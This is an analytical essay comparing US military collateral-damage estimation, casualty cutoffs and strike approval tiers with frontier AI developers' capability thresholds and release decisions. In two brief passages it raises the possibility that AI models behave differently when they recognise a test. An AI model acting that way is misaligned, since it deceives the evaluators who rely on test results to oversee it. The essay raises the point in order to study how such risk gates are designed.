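# Casualty Limits and Command Approval in Military Targeting as a Model for Frontier AI Risk Gates

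## What is a risk gate, and why compare AI labs with military targeting?

A risk gate is a point where an activity stops until someone has made a stated estimate of the harm and a named person has approved continuing. Both the US military and the companies that build the most capable AI models have used risk gates. Before many air strikes, US military staff estimate how many civilians the strike will kill or injure. For much of the period between 2003 and 2018, they also compared that estimate with a number fixed in advance, and a strike above the number needed approval from someone more senior. AI companies have since adopted a similar procedure. They test whether a new model has reached a described level of dangerous ability, and if it has, their policies call for stronger safeguards and a decision by senior staff.

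The military gate is older, and its use is recorded in investigations, released documents and officers' recollections. AI gates are only a few years old and mostly concern harms that have not yet happened, so anyone designing one has reason to look at the military record. However, a bomb does its damage at once and in a known place. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI model's abilities turn into harm only through the people who misuse them and the weaknesses of whatever those people attack. Military lessons about how people behave around an estimate and a limit are therefore more likely to carry over to AI than lessons about how to calculate the estimate.

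### The five parts of a risk gate

A complete risk gate has five parts:

- an estimate of the harm that the activity would cause;
- a statement of uncertainty, which tells the decision-maker how far the estimate could be wrong and why;
- a limit to compare the estimate with;
- an approver for each sign-off tier, meaning the level of seniority that a given level of estimated risk requires;
- a record of the estimate, the decision and the reasons, so that others can check them later.

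Passing a decision to a higher tier, because the estimate or the uncertainty exceeds a limit, is called escalation.

One strike in Iraq illustrates these parts. On 17 March 2017 the United States bombed a building in West Mosul to kill two snipers on its second floor. The bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State (ISIS) had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. According to Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the region, received conflicting information on whether the estimated risk to civilians was high. The uncertainty was large because bad weather had prevented video monitoring of the building for two days. The limit in such operations was the non-combatant casualty cutoff value (NCV), the casualty estimate above which a strike needed higher approval. Defense Daily gives no figure for this strike. The approver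 was Brigadier General John Richardson, who held authority over strikes from a base at Erbil. The record is a later investigation by Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who found that Richardson had not known about the civilians and would have refused the strike if he had. The strike had proper approval, and the record was good enough to explain the failure. But the estimate had missed more than 100 people, and nothing in the published account suggests that the two days without video caused the decision to be referred to a higher commander.

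The counterpart at an AI company is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Sixteen developers signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have published frameworks since. The central device is the capability threshold, a described level of AI ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a decision at a higher level. Jackson and colleagues observe that most thresholds are qualitative. A typical one is met when a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Uplift is how much the model's help increases a person's chance of causing harm. Some laws instead use harm thresholds, which set the limit by the amount of harm. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, addresses risks of events that cause more than 50 deaths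 or over $1 billion in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' policies and found that rules for go/no-go decisions were the best developed element of their decision-making. The policies were much vaguer about who owns the risk. Nine of the twelve scored 25% or less on this, and only Microsoft clearly designated the executives responsible.

Suppose, then, that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has trained a new model and wants to release it.

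The estimate comes from tests of what the model can do, such as how much it helps someone develop a biological weapon. It is uncertain because these tests are better at showing whether an ability exists than how likely or damaging its use would be. The experts whom Jackson and colleagues consulted also worried that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The limit is a capability threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Crossing it leads to stronger evaluations, safeguards on deployment and tighter security for the model itself, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that the approvers at leading developers are people like Responsible Scaling Officers, chief scientists and chief executives, or safety committees. The record includes the risk assessments that Senate Bill 53 requires large developers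 to publish.

This gate differs from the one used for the Mosul strike in what it estimates and who approves the decision. It estimates an AI model's ability rather than a number of casualties. Its approval tiers are all within one company, while the military's ran up through the regional commander and the defense secretary to the president. The approver may also no longer be a person, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that developers could soon delegate some go/no-go decisions to AI agents.

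### Proportionality, and the number on top of it

The law of war limits civilian deaths in an otherwise lawful attack through a rule of proportionality, with no fixed casualty number. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) sets out the customary version, which prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions uses the same test. The United States has not joined that protocol, but the protocol's main targeting rules reflect customary law, which applies to every state.

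The proportionality test depends on what the attacker knew or should have known beforehand, so a high death toll does not by itself make a strike unlawful. Defense Daily argues that the Mosul strike did not break the rule. The test also weighs civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit. Writers with military experience in Just Security, an online law journal, call the judgement highly subjective for that reason, and think that civilians get more protection in practice from the duties that come before it. Attackers must first verify the target, which US forces do through positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the object of the attack is a legitimate military target. They must then take feasible precautions, such as choosing another time of day, and apply the proportionality test to the harm that remains.

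A numerical limit is a policy added to the legal requirement, and it determines who must approve a strike. Just Security gives the example of a strike with a casualty estimate of two. If commanders judge that two deaths would not be excessive, the strike is lawful, but the operation's rules may still require approval from a one-star general instead of a lower-ranking targeting team. Legality depends on the target's value, so a strike under the limit can be unlawful if the target has almost no value, and one over the limit can be lawful if the target is important enough. Commanders consider that value when they set limits. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the campaign against ISIS, told Defense Daily that the cutoff for Osama bin Laden would have been 30, while for a low-level commander it was typically zero. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objects that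 a cutoff of zero is far stricter than the law requires and gives the enemy time.

Capability thresholds have the same gap between the trigger and the judgement. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* calls a threshold a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule, because two equally capable models can deserve different treatment if, for example, attackers can already get similar help elsewhere. But AI developers have no rule of comparable age and standing behind their thresholds that specifies what to weigh the harm against.

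### Deliberate and dynamic strikes

The care that goes into an estimate depends on the time available. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the manual for all US services, distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting mainly by timing. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners already know. They check each one against the law and the commander's guidance, put it on a list, and either schedule the strike or hold it ready until the target appears. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up unexpectedly, or that planners knew about but had not selected in the current cycle. The manual associates it with current operations, usually a 24-hour period, and in combat the decision may have to come within minutes. The US Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* warns against confusing this distinction with the one between fixed and moving targets, because planners can often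 schedule strikes on moving targets.

The manual sets the same general standard of diligence for deliberate and dynamic targets but accepts less detail about dynamic ones. When there is no time for the full estimation procedure, pilots, drone operators or controllers on the ground make a quicker estimate in the field, and the writers in Just Security concede that civilians are at greatest risk when there is little time to deliberate. An AI release is closer to a deliberate strike, since the developer picks the date and can move it, although the casualty limit grew out of a dynamic case.

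### The missed strike of October 2001

Before September 2001, Gersten says, American forces did not discuss a casualty limit as such. The commander, and sometimes the pilot or the tank crew, weighed civilian harm against military advantage. In his view, armed drones changed this. They could watch a target for a long time and show the picture on many screens at once, so people far from the fighting, especially lawyers, began to take part in the decision.

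On 7 October 2001, the first night of the air war in Afghanistan, a CIA Predator drone found Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban, in Kandahar. Gersten, then a major, headed the Predator operations cell under Lieutenant General Chuck Wald, who ran the air campaign from Saudi Arabia. By Gersten's account, the identification was certain and Wald tried to order a strike. A lawyer at CENTCOM's headquarters in Florida objected that the four people around Omar were civilians. Gersten replied that they were bodyguards and that his team had been watching Omar for three days. The lawyer told him he could not prove it. Omar drove away, and the Americans lost him.

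Several months later CENTCOM held a conference to set casualty limits in advance. Gersten says the limits were for use against "primarily the lawyers and other second guessers". If the president had already accepted a limit of six, and four bystanders were present, Wald could go ahead and his superiors could tell the lawyer to stand down. Commanders also learned from the limits how many civilian deaths the president and CENTCOM would tolerate. The limit for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30, and the term NCV was in use by 2011. Gersten has doubts about fixed limits because they don't account for the confusion and speed of combat.

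In his example, the dispute that night was over whether the four were bodyguards or civilians. Under a limit of six, nobody would need to find out, because the strike would be allowed even if all four were civilians, as the lawyer assumed. The law would still require Wald to weigh the four lives against the value of the target, but the limit would have removed the objection that raised the question of their status. Casualty cutoffs restrained strikes in many operations, but by Gersten's account they were introduced partly to permit them.

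Gersten was speaking about twenty years after the event, and other accounts of the night differ from his. In *How We Missed Mullah Omar*, Whittle (2014) writes that General Tommy Franks, the head of CENTCOM, planned to decide for himself whether the danger to civilians was too great. President Bush and Defense Secretary Rumsfeld had stressed to Franks that civilian deaths could turn potential friends into enemies. The journalist Seymour Hersh also attributed the caution to Franks in an interview on CNN's *America Strikes Back* (2001) a week after the strike, saying that Franks had told his legal officer that they should make sure they had the right man.

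The drone did eventually fire, which Gersten's version leaves out. *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike* (Woods, 2015) reports that the strike destroyed a vehicle outside the building where Omar had stopped and killed several bodyguards, and that Omar escaped in the confusion. Wald had heard an unknown voice give clearance to fire, and The Intercept (2015) reports that no one is exactly sure who gave the order. Franks later complained that combat needs one line of authority, and that this operation had involved CENTCOM, the Pentagon, the White House and the CIA.

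If these accounts are right, the gate that night lacked a clear approver, and setting a casualty number does not establish who the approver is. The accounts do not contradict what Gersten says about the later conference, but Defense Daily cites no second witness for his version, so the motive he describes is best taken as one well-placed officer's view.

### Earlier comparisons

Little work seems to compare the approval of air strikes with the approval of AI models. Jackson and colleagues note that work on "red lines" for AI borrows from humanitarian law and arms control. That work draws on the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which forbid those weapons outright, whereas a casualty cutoff sends the decision to someone more senior. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) concerns AI tools used in targeting, and argues that heavy reliance on computation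 can crowd out the judgement that proportionality requires.

The nearest precedent, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), measures AI developers against the safety standards of nuclear and defence engineering. It draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy experts should only quantify a risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper bound of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of deciding for society how much risk to accept, and of using an arms race with China to justify loose limits.

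An AI company that writes its own threshold, tests its own model and approves its own release combines roles that Starr wanted to keep apart. The military's casualty cutoff did better in one respect because, by Gersten's account, the president and the head of CENTCOM set the tolerance for the officers who worked under it. But Starr didn't consider armed forces a good guide to acceptable risk either, because he thought that they, like autocratic governments, give too much weight to the welfare of the regime and too little to the individual. The civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan whom the cutoff counted had no say in setting it.

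## How does the US military estimate civilian deaths before a strike?

Collateral damage estimation (CDE) is the US military's standard five-level method for judging the risk that a planned strike poses to civilians. The most detailed public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction numbered CJCSI 3160.01B. It applied to every service and regional command and drew on lessons from Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and the campaign against ISIS. The Joint Chiefs did not approve it for public release, but the Defense Department has since published it.

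Trained analysts make the estimates, usually in an operations centre. Their course takes five days and requires at least a Secret security clearance, according to a syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2021). An analyst who goes twelve months without making an estimate has to recertify.

The number they produce includes injuries, though it is often described as expected deaths. The instruction uses the military's general definition of a casualty, which covers the dead, missing, ill and injured. An earlier briefing, the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), refers more plainly to civilians "injured or killed". The formula doesn't separate deaths from injuries, so an estimate of five could mean five deaths, five injuries or a mixture.

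### Five questions before any strike

The method comes down to five questions, which staff must answer before attacking any target:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause?
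5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Only the fourth question requires a number, and analysts answer it after trying to remove the risk. The fifth covers both whether the strike is legally proportionate and who must approve it. The casualty estimate informs both decisions, but it can settle only who must approve the strike.

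The Joint Chiefs of Staff also limit how much weight an estimate should carry. Commanders may decide that the objective, the law or the danger to their own forces outweighs it. The Joint Chiefs also say that staff should not use the estimation method as the only justification for delaying an attack on a lawful target. This rule is consistent with Gersten's account, in which casualty limits served partly to stop lawyers from delaying strikes.

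### Levels 1 to 4: looking for civilians near the target

At the first four levels, analysts draw a hazard area around the target and check it for collateral objects, meaning civilian buildings, vehicles and other things that do not support the enemy's military. They don't count people at these levels. If they find no collateral objects, the result is "low", the analysis stops, and the method supports a strike under the conditions of that level. If they find any, the result is "high" and they go on to the next level.

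Level 1 is the most important and most complex step, according to the instruction. The analyst first confirms that someone has identified the target and that the operation's rules allow an attack on it. If the analyst can't confirm both, the process stops. The analyst then draws the largest hazard area, one wide enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory, and searches it. The analyst may ignore a building only if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a house without a roof.

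Levels 2, 3 and 4 repeat the search over smaller and smaller areas. Each reduction comes from tighter restrictions on how the strike may be carried out. These restrictions leave the attacking force with fewer options, which can make the mission more likely to fail or put the force in more danger. A commander who accepts a "low" at level 4 has reduced the risk to civilians partly by accepting more risk to the mission or the force.

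Some targets need a level 5 analysis whatever the map shows. These include dual-use targets, such as power stations, which serve both military and civilian purposes. They also include targets where planners cannot avoid a chemical, radiological or environmental hazard, or cannot avoid endangering civilians whom the enemy has forced or tricked into acting as human shields. When analysts do not know whether human shields are there voluntarily, they must treat them as protected civilians.

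The size of each hazard area depends on how much risk the military accepts at its edge. At levels 1 to 3, an unprotected person standing there on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform would have less than a 10 percent chance of being seriously wounded. A serious wound is one that needs treatment at a medical facility.

Level 4 uses a tolerance for damage to buildings because it assumes that civilians will be indoors and that falling structures and debris cause most injuries there. The instruction words the limit on structural damage from the blast in two ways. One passage refers to less than 1 percent damage, and another to less than a 1 percent probability of damage. A building certain to suffer half a percent of damage would meet the first limit but not the second. The instruction also states that nobody had characterised the effects of debris thrown by a blast, although combat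 experience had shown it to be a significant hazard to civilians.

A "low" result therefore leaves some risk. If ten people stand just outside the line at level 3, each with a risk close to 10 percent, on average about one of them would be seriously wounded in a strike for which nobody had estimated casualties. The true risk at the line may be smaller, since the reference tables round distances up. But a summary chart in the Joint Staff briefing omits the tolerance and marks casualties as "no" for levels 1 to 4 and "yes" for level 5. A commander who saw only the chart could easily take "low" to mean none. Readers could make the same mistake when AI developers report that a model falls below a capability threshold, and most of those thresholds are qualitative, with no stated tolerance to consult.

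A target rated "high" at a level below 5 goes on to a more detailed analysis, which may still find a way to reduce the risk. If the target is still rated "high" at level 5, there is no further analysis, so the decision goes to a more senior person.

### Level 5: the casualty estimate

At level 5 the analyst lists every civilian building or outdoor area that the strike could still affect, and calculates an estimate for each:

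**casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor**

To estimate the affected area, the analyst multiplies the building's length, width and number of floors to get the total floor area, then judges what fraction of it lies inside the hazard area, to the nearest 5 percent.

The number of people per 1,000 square feet comes from a population table. It lists densities for different kinds of place, including several types of housing, schools, hospitals, restaurants and stadiums, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The published instruction contains only a blank form because each regional command is responsible for its own figures. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the tables. The densities are standard maximums for each activity, so they should usually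 overstate the number of people present. Commands can replace them with figures based on intelligence about the "pattern of life", the observed routine of people at a particular place. These figures are valid only while the observation continues.

The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area who are likely to be killed or injured. It is 1.0 for people outdoors and for people in a building that reaches into the inner half of the hazard area, and 0.25 for people in a building that touches only the outer half. Because there are no values between these, a small change in where a building appears to stand can multiply its casualty estimate by four.

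The analyst adds up the results for all the buildings, separately for day, night and special events. The total also includes any human shields and specialists' estimates for dangers such as a chemical release or a flood. The analyst rounds up to the next whole number only after adding everything together. Two buildings with estimates of 2.4 each total 4.8, which rounds up to 5, whereas rounding each building first would give 6.

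The last step is to compare the total with the NCV, which the president or the defense secretary normally sets in the rules for the operation. An estimate above the NCV is "high", and one at or below it is "low". If the estimate exceeds the NCV only at certain times, it is still "low", but with a restriction on when the strike may take place.

### A worked example

Suppose an operation has an NCV of 5 and a strike would affect one civilian building. The building has 1,500 square feet of floor space, a quarter of it inside the hazard area, so the affected area is 375 square feet. The casualty factor is 1.0. The population densities in this example are invented.

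At 13 people per 1,000 square feet by day, the estimate is 0.375 × 13 × 1.0 = 4.875, rounded up to 5. At 20 people per 1,000 square feet by night, it is 0.375 × 20 × 1.0 = 7.5, rounded up to 8. The daytime estimate equals the NCV of 5 and the night-time estimate exceeds it, so the result is "low, day attack only".

Suppose the table gives 14 people by day. The daytime estimate is then 5.25, which rounds up to 6. Both estimates are above the NCV, so the result is "high", and the decision goes to the defense secretary or the president unless they have delegated it.

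| Assumptions | Day estimate | Night estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 people by day, 25% of the building affected, factor 1.0 | 5 | 8 | Low, day attack only |
| 14 people by day, 25% affected, factor 1.0 | 6 | 8 | High |
| 13 people by day, 30% affected, factor 1.0 | 6 | 9 | High |
| 14 people by day, 25% affected, factor 0.25 | 2 | 2 | Low at any time |

Assuming one more person per 1,000 square feet changes who must approve the strike, even though this adds only about a third of a person in the affected part of this building. Raising the affected fraction, which an analyst judges from an image, by one 5 percent step also changes the approver. Close to the limit, the level of approval can therefore depend on differences much smaller than anyone could observe. A slightly lower but defensible reading of the image could be enough for an analyst to stay under the limit without inventing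 anything.

The timing rule gives planners a useful incentive. In the first row, they can avoid escalation by striking when fewer people are in the building, which is a real precaution. A limit on an AI model could work similarly if a developer could stay under it by restricting access or adding safeguards. It would work less well if the easiest way to stay under it were to change an assumption.

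### How the method deals with uncertainty

Analysts lean towards higher estimates by rounding up, starting from maximum population densities and counting human shields whose status is unknown. When nearby buildings differ in strength, analysts may base the analysis on the weakest one, which tends to raise the estimate, or assess each building separately, which takes longer but gives a more refined figure. Two qualified analysts could therefore follow the instruction correctly and reach different numbers for the same strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require analysts to use a consistent technique and record their assumptions.

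Identifying the target, which comes before the calculation, is a much larger source of uncertainty. The 2009 briefing requires "reasonable certainty" for positive identification. The 2015 instruction instead defines it as identification based on observing and analysing the target's characteristics, and gives no level of certainty. The Joint Chiefs also reworded the first of the five questions to show that identification is primarily someone else's job and that the analyst only confirms it has been done. Yet according to operational feedback cited in a footnote to that question, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

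The formula can't correct a mistake about what the target is. It counts people in the civilian buildings around a target, and counts those inside the target only in special cases, such as a dual-use facility. If staff mistake a family home for a command post, the family doesn't appear in the estimate, however carefully the analyst measures the houses next door. Tests of AI models can fail in a similar way. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a more precise score won't show what it can do outside the test.

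Under the instruction, images used for an estimate should be no more than 90 days old, though the joint force commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. An analyst who has no image from the past 90 days must present the additional risk to the commander. Analysts must also tell the commander, either aloud or on the graphic that accompanies the estimate, about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind the measures for reducing harm, including the quality of the underlying information. The assumptions then go into the target's electronic file, where later reviewers can find them.

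The comparison with the NCV doesn't account for the quality of the evidence behind an estimate. If the NCV is 5, an estimate of five deaths counts as "low" whether it comes from continuous surveillance or from a generic population table and an old photograph. The commander may hear very different briefings about the two estimates, but the NCV doesn't require either to go to a higher tier.

Commanders also had to treat a target as "sensitive", and refer it to a more senior officer, if its likely political consequences or other serious effects exceeded limits in the operation's rules. A target was also sensitive if the weapon's effects would cross a national border, even if the casualty estimate was low. Doubt about the casualty estimate did not trigger a referral. In Mosul, a rule that required referral after a gap in surveillance could have brought the strike to a more senior officer. An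 AI developer could adopt a similar rule without being able to calculate harm precisely. For example, it could require staff to refer a release to more senior decision-makers when testers had too little time or access.

### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list several things that the method does not account for:

- people passing by, including pedestrians and people in cars, whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty;
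- weapons that malfunction, unknown errors in delivery, and crews who change their tactics;
- secondary explosions, such as those from a weapons store or a fuel tank, because analysts cannot measure or predict them consistently.

The tables also assume rolling ground and soft soil, but the danger can reach significantly farther on flat, open terrain. Most of these omissions lower the estimate, while the rounding and the maximum densities raise it. The instruction gives no figure comparing the two effects, and only a check against actual casualties could show which is larger.

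The standard calculation can leave out something important. In the Mosul strike, it would have left out the ISIS explosives that the bomb set off, even if the analysts had known how many people were inside the building.

The Joint Chiefs warned that analysts and commanders should not mistake the values for "ground truth", and that a level 5 estimate should "never be portrayed as a precise 'casualty count'". Commanders were supposed to treat the estimate as approximate when they weighed a strike, but under the NCV a difference of one casualty still determined who had the authority to approve it. This is hard to avoid with a fixed limit, but the NCV's designers could at least have required extra review for estimates close to it.

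The instruction also does not require the full procedure for tank guns and some other direct-fire weapons. Aircrews and ground controllers make quick estimates in the field, typically by voice, which the instruction describes as a "degraded mode" with more opportunity for risk. Someone in the approval chain should be a certified analyst, and staff should document the estimate for later review.

Cyber operations are the exclusion most relevant to AI. In 2015 the military had no joint method for estimating their unintended effects. Damage could spread through networks that soldiers and civilians shared, and a system a thousand miles from the target could be more exposed than one nearby if it had closer network links to the target or similar code. The Joint Chiefs advised commands to work with US Cyber Command on a repeatable method, and said that any new method should address the same five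 questions, with considerations adapted to cyber operations.

So when the military assessed harm that spreads through software, it kept the same questions but did not use floor areas or population tables. Misuse of an AI model is more like a cyber operation than a bombing, and an AI developer could likewise ask who is exposed, whether safeguards would reduce the harm, how much harm would remain and who should decide. The developer would need its own way of determining who should decide.

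### Versions after 2015

The method has changed repeatedly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) replaced a 2007 manual on estimating casualties and was revised in 2012 and 2015. The next version, CJCSI 3160.01C, is dated 9 April 2018, and Defense Daily describes it as classified. Little about its 2021 successor, CJCSI 3160.01D, appears to be public beyond its number and date. The Pentagon has told Defense Daily that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes, so the levels, tolerances and formula may have changed since 2015.

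In the 2015 method, a final "high" meant an estimate above the NCV, but that definition lost its basis when the military dropped the NCV from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018 and later joined Human Rights Watch, told Defense Daily that such a number forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable before they enter a new theatre of war. Analysts can still calculate a casualty estimate of six without an NCV, but it is not publicly clear what they now compare it with, or whether any figure still sends a strike to a higher approver automatically.

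## Who had to approve a strike above the limit, and did they ever refuse?

It is hard to find out how senior officers and officials handled strikes that exceeded the NCV, because much of the public evidence comes from officers describing their own campaigns. Two officers, one speaking about the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the other about the war against ISIS, each described a series of requests, none of which was refused.

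### The sign-off tiers

By default, a strike above the NCV went to the defense secretary or the president through a procedure called Sensitive Target Approval and Review (STAR). The 2009 Joint Staff briefing lists no other approvers, but the 2015 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction allowed the rules for an operation to delegate the decision to someone lower in the chain of command.

Defense Daily lists four approvers above the strike commander: the head of the air operations centre, the head of the regional command, the defense secretary and the president. According to a former senior military lawyer quoted in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* (2016), the rules matched ranges of expected casualties to levels of command. In an example with invented figures, a strike commander could approve strikes with an estimate of 0, the air operations centre up to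 5, and CENTCOM, the regional command, up to 15. The air operations centre could then approve a strike with an estimate of 4, but one with 12 would go to CENTCOM and one with 20 would go to Washington. If CENTCOM's limit were raised to 20, it could approve that last strike itself, even though neither the estimate nor the law had changed.

If the president and the defense secretary gave no guidance on these figures, the head of the regional command could set limits for the region, as long as the limits complied with the law and any other national policy.

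Several limits could apply in one country at the same time. BuzzFeed News reports that special operations forces, other US forces and the wider coalition could each have a different NCV, and so could individual operations within each group. In Afghanistan in 2009, according to the Joint Staff, the rules depended on the nationality of the aircraft. So an American jet and a European one over the same village could need approval from different people. For a strike in Afghanistan, targeting staff at the coalition's headquarters, the air operations centre and CENTCOM worked on the estimate together, then briefed the commander, who approved or rejected the strike.

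Senior approvers, including the defense secretary, had to apply the same legal test as a junior commander, though they had a wider view of the political consequences. Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer, told BuzzFeed News that neither law nor doctrine contains a table showing, for instance, that a tank is worth two civilian casualties. An officer knew from the NCV when to request approval, but the approver had no comparable rule for when to refuse. For that reason alone, one would expect few refusals.

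### Iraq, 2003: the limit of 30

During the invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any planned strike they thought likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all of them received approval. The limit became public in July 2003, after Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who had commanded the allied air war, presented its lessons to American and allied officers. Gordon (2003) reported on the briefing and interviewed Moseley for the New York Times article *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002*.

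Allied aircraft carried out about 20,000 strikes in the war, so roughly one proposal went to Rumsfeld for every 400 strikes. Still, fifty strikes with more than 30 expected deaths each add up to over 1,500 expected deaths, if the planners' figures were right and every approved strike went ahead.

Some later accounts give the limit as 50. In 2009 Senator John Kerry asked the Pentagon whether officials still had to sign off on strikes expected to kill 50 or more civilians, as he said they had in Iraq. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, published his question. Kerry cited Gordon's New York Times report of 20 July 2003, but that report gives the limit as 30 and the number of strikes as "more than 50". The most likely explanation is that someone confused the two figures. The Pentagon's reply might have settled the matter, but the published record has only the word "deleted" in its place.

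On the day Gordon's article appeared, the Washington Post also reported a limit of 30. Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* (2003) relies on the Post but describes the limit as 30 casualties, while Gordon wrote of deaths.

The number 29 comes from Marc Garlasco, a former defense intelligence analyst who worked on targeting for the invasion. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion* quotes his 2007 interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. Garlasco said that up to 29 expected deaths in a strike on Saddam Hussein were "not a problem", but that at 30 his team had to go to Rumsfeld or President Bush for approval. Gordon's threshold of "more than 30" is one higher, since it would let a strike with exactly 30 expected deaths go ahead without Rumsfeld.

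The claim that nobody refused a request appears in more than one account, but it comes from one witness, Moseley. Andrew Cockburn's book *Kill Chain*, quoted in Business Insider, calls higher approval "pretty much pro forma" and says that commanders asked at least fifty times without a refusal. Cockburn attributes this to Moseley, and Gordon's report in effect does too. Moseley ran the air campaign and was in a position to know, but he was also presenting his own command's record.

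A senior CENTCOM official gave Human Rights Watch a different count. By this account, CENTCOM listed 24 to 28 targets with high casualty estimates, all connected to the command of Iraqi forces. Officers briefed the list "all the way to Bush" and told him how many civilians would die even in the best conditions. US forces then hit 20 of the targets. The official may have meant only targets planned before the war, while Moseley counted requests made throughout it. The official didn't explain why US forces didn't hit the other four to eight. Bush or Rumsfeld may have refused some of them, or the course of the war may have made the strikes unnecessary.

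The limit also applied to each strike separately. The United States launched 50 rapidly planned air strikes at Iraqi leaders during the invasion and killed none of the intended targets. Human Rights Watch investigated four of these strikes and found that they killed 42 civilians, 18 of them in the deadliest strike. Even if planners had forecast these deaths perfectly, each of the four strikes would have fallen below Rumsfeld's limit. Someone reviewing all 50 strikes together might have asked why they kept failing, but the rule of 30 did not require such a review.

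An AI developer that reviews each release separately could have the same problem. Several models could each fall below a capability threshold while their combined harm grew.

### The war against the Islamic State

In May 2013 President Obama announced a much stricter standard for strikes on terrorists, requiring "near-certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured. When the bombing of ISIS began in Iraq and Syria the following year, the White House said that this standard did not apply there. Dilanian (2014), in *Obama administration eases policy on preventing civilian casualties in Iraq, Syria*, reports the official reason that the standard covered only action outside "areas of active hostilities". He adds that, in practice, rules from a campaign of small drone strikes against individuals were too restrictive for an air war in which cruise missiles and large guided bombs had to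 destroy buildings.

Nevertheless, the NCV was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, according to Defense Daily. A zero limit is less strict than a near-certainty standard, because a senior officer can approve an exception. BuzzFeed News found the limit written as "NCV = 0" in a declassified inquiry into a strike on an ISIS checkpoint at Hatra, in northern Iraq, in March 2015. The strike probably killed four civilians, including a child. According to BuzzFeed News, the inquiry found that the strike had violated the limit. The NCV applied to the casualty estimate made before a strike, so unexpected deaths alone would not have breached it.

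By April 2016 the rules were looser. Six anonymous defense officials told Military Times, a newspaper for the armed forces, that the acceptable number of casualties depended on the target's value and location. Several areas had a limit of up to 10, and the most senior of the six officials put the limit at 10 or more in places with intense fighting. Such an area could be as small as a city block, and the permission could last only a few hours.

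Since the previous autumn, the Pentagon had also given Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who ran the war, more authority to approve strikes that could kill civilians. Riskier missions had previously gone to CENTCOM for approval, which took time, and some targets disappeared while commanders waited. The White House still had to approve the riskiest missions.

Peter Gersten, who had been present at the missed strike on Mullah Omar in 2001, was by then MacFarland's deputy for operations and intelligence. He told Defense Daily that when he expected to need a limit of 14 or 15, he first called MacFarland, who eventually told him to stop calling and ask CENTCOM directly. Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, the head of CENTCOM, at night to ask for an NCV of 15. He said Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best.

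The number is a figure of speech, and Gersten published no tally, so his description of the calls is more informative. He says Austin did not question the estimate or the value of the target, and relied on Gersten's own judgement of proportionality. If that is accurate, Austin accepted the risk as the more senior officer but did not assess the strike a second time. Gersten defends this on grounds of speed, and said that a proper discussion, when there was time for one, would take hours.

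Approval moved further down the chain of command in December 2016. A change that month let MacFarland's successor, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, delegate approval of certain strikes, according to a military spokesman quoted by The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. The spokesman said that every strike still needed approval from both a coalition officer and an Iraqi officer, and denied that the change altered the tolerance for civilian casualties. Defense Daily says the rules were relaxed at that time. Both accounts could be right, since a commander can delegate a decision without changing any casualty limit. Three months later, a one-star general approved the Mosul strike.

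| Campaign | Reported limit | Approver above the limit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense secretary or president | Gordon; Garlasco, in Business Insider |
| Iraq, during the troop surge from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Not reported | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, during the troop surge around 2010 | 9, or as low as 1 | Not reported | Military Times; BuzzFeed News |
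| ISIS, before the changes of late 2015 | 0 for most targets | CENTCOM for riskier missions | Defense Daily; Military Times |
| ISIS, early 2016 | Up to 10 in several areas, sometimes more | White House for the riskiest missions | Military Times |

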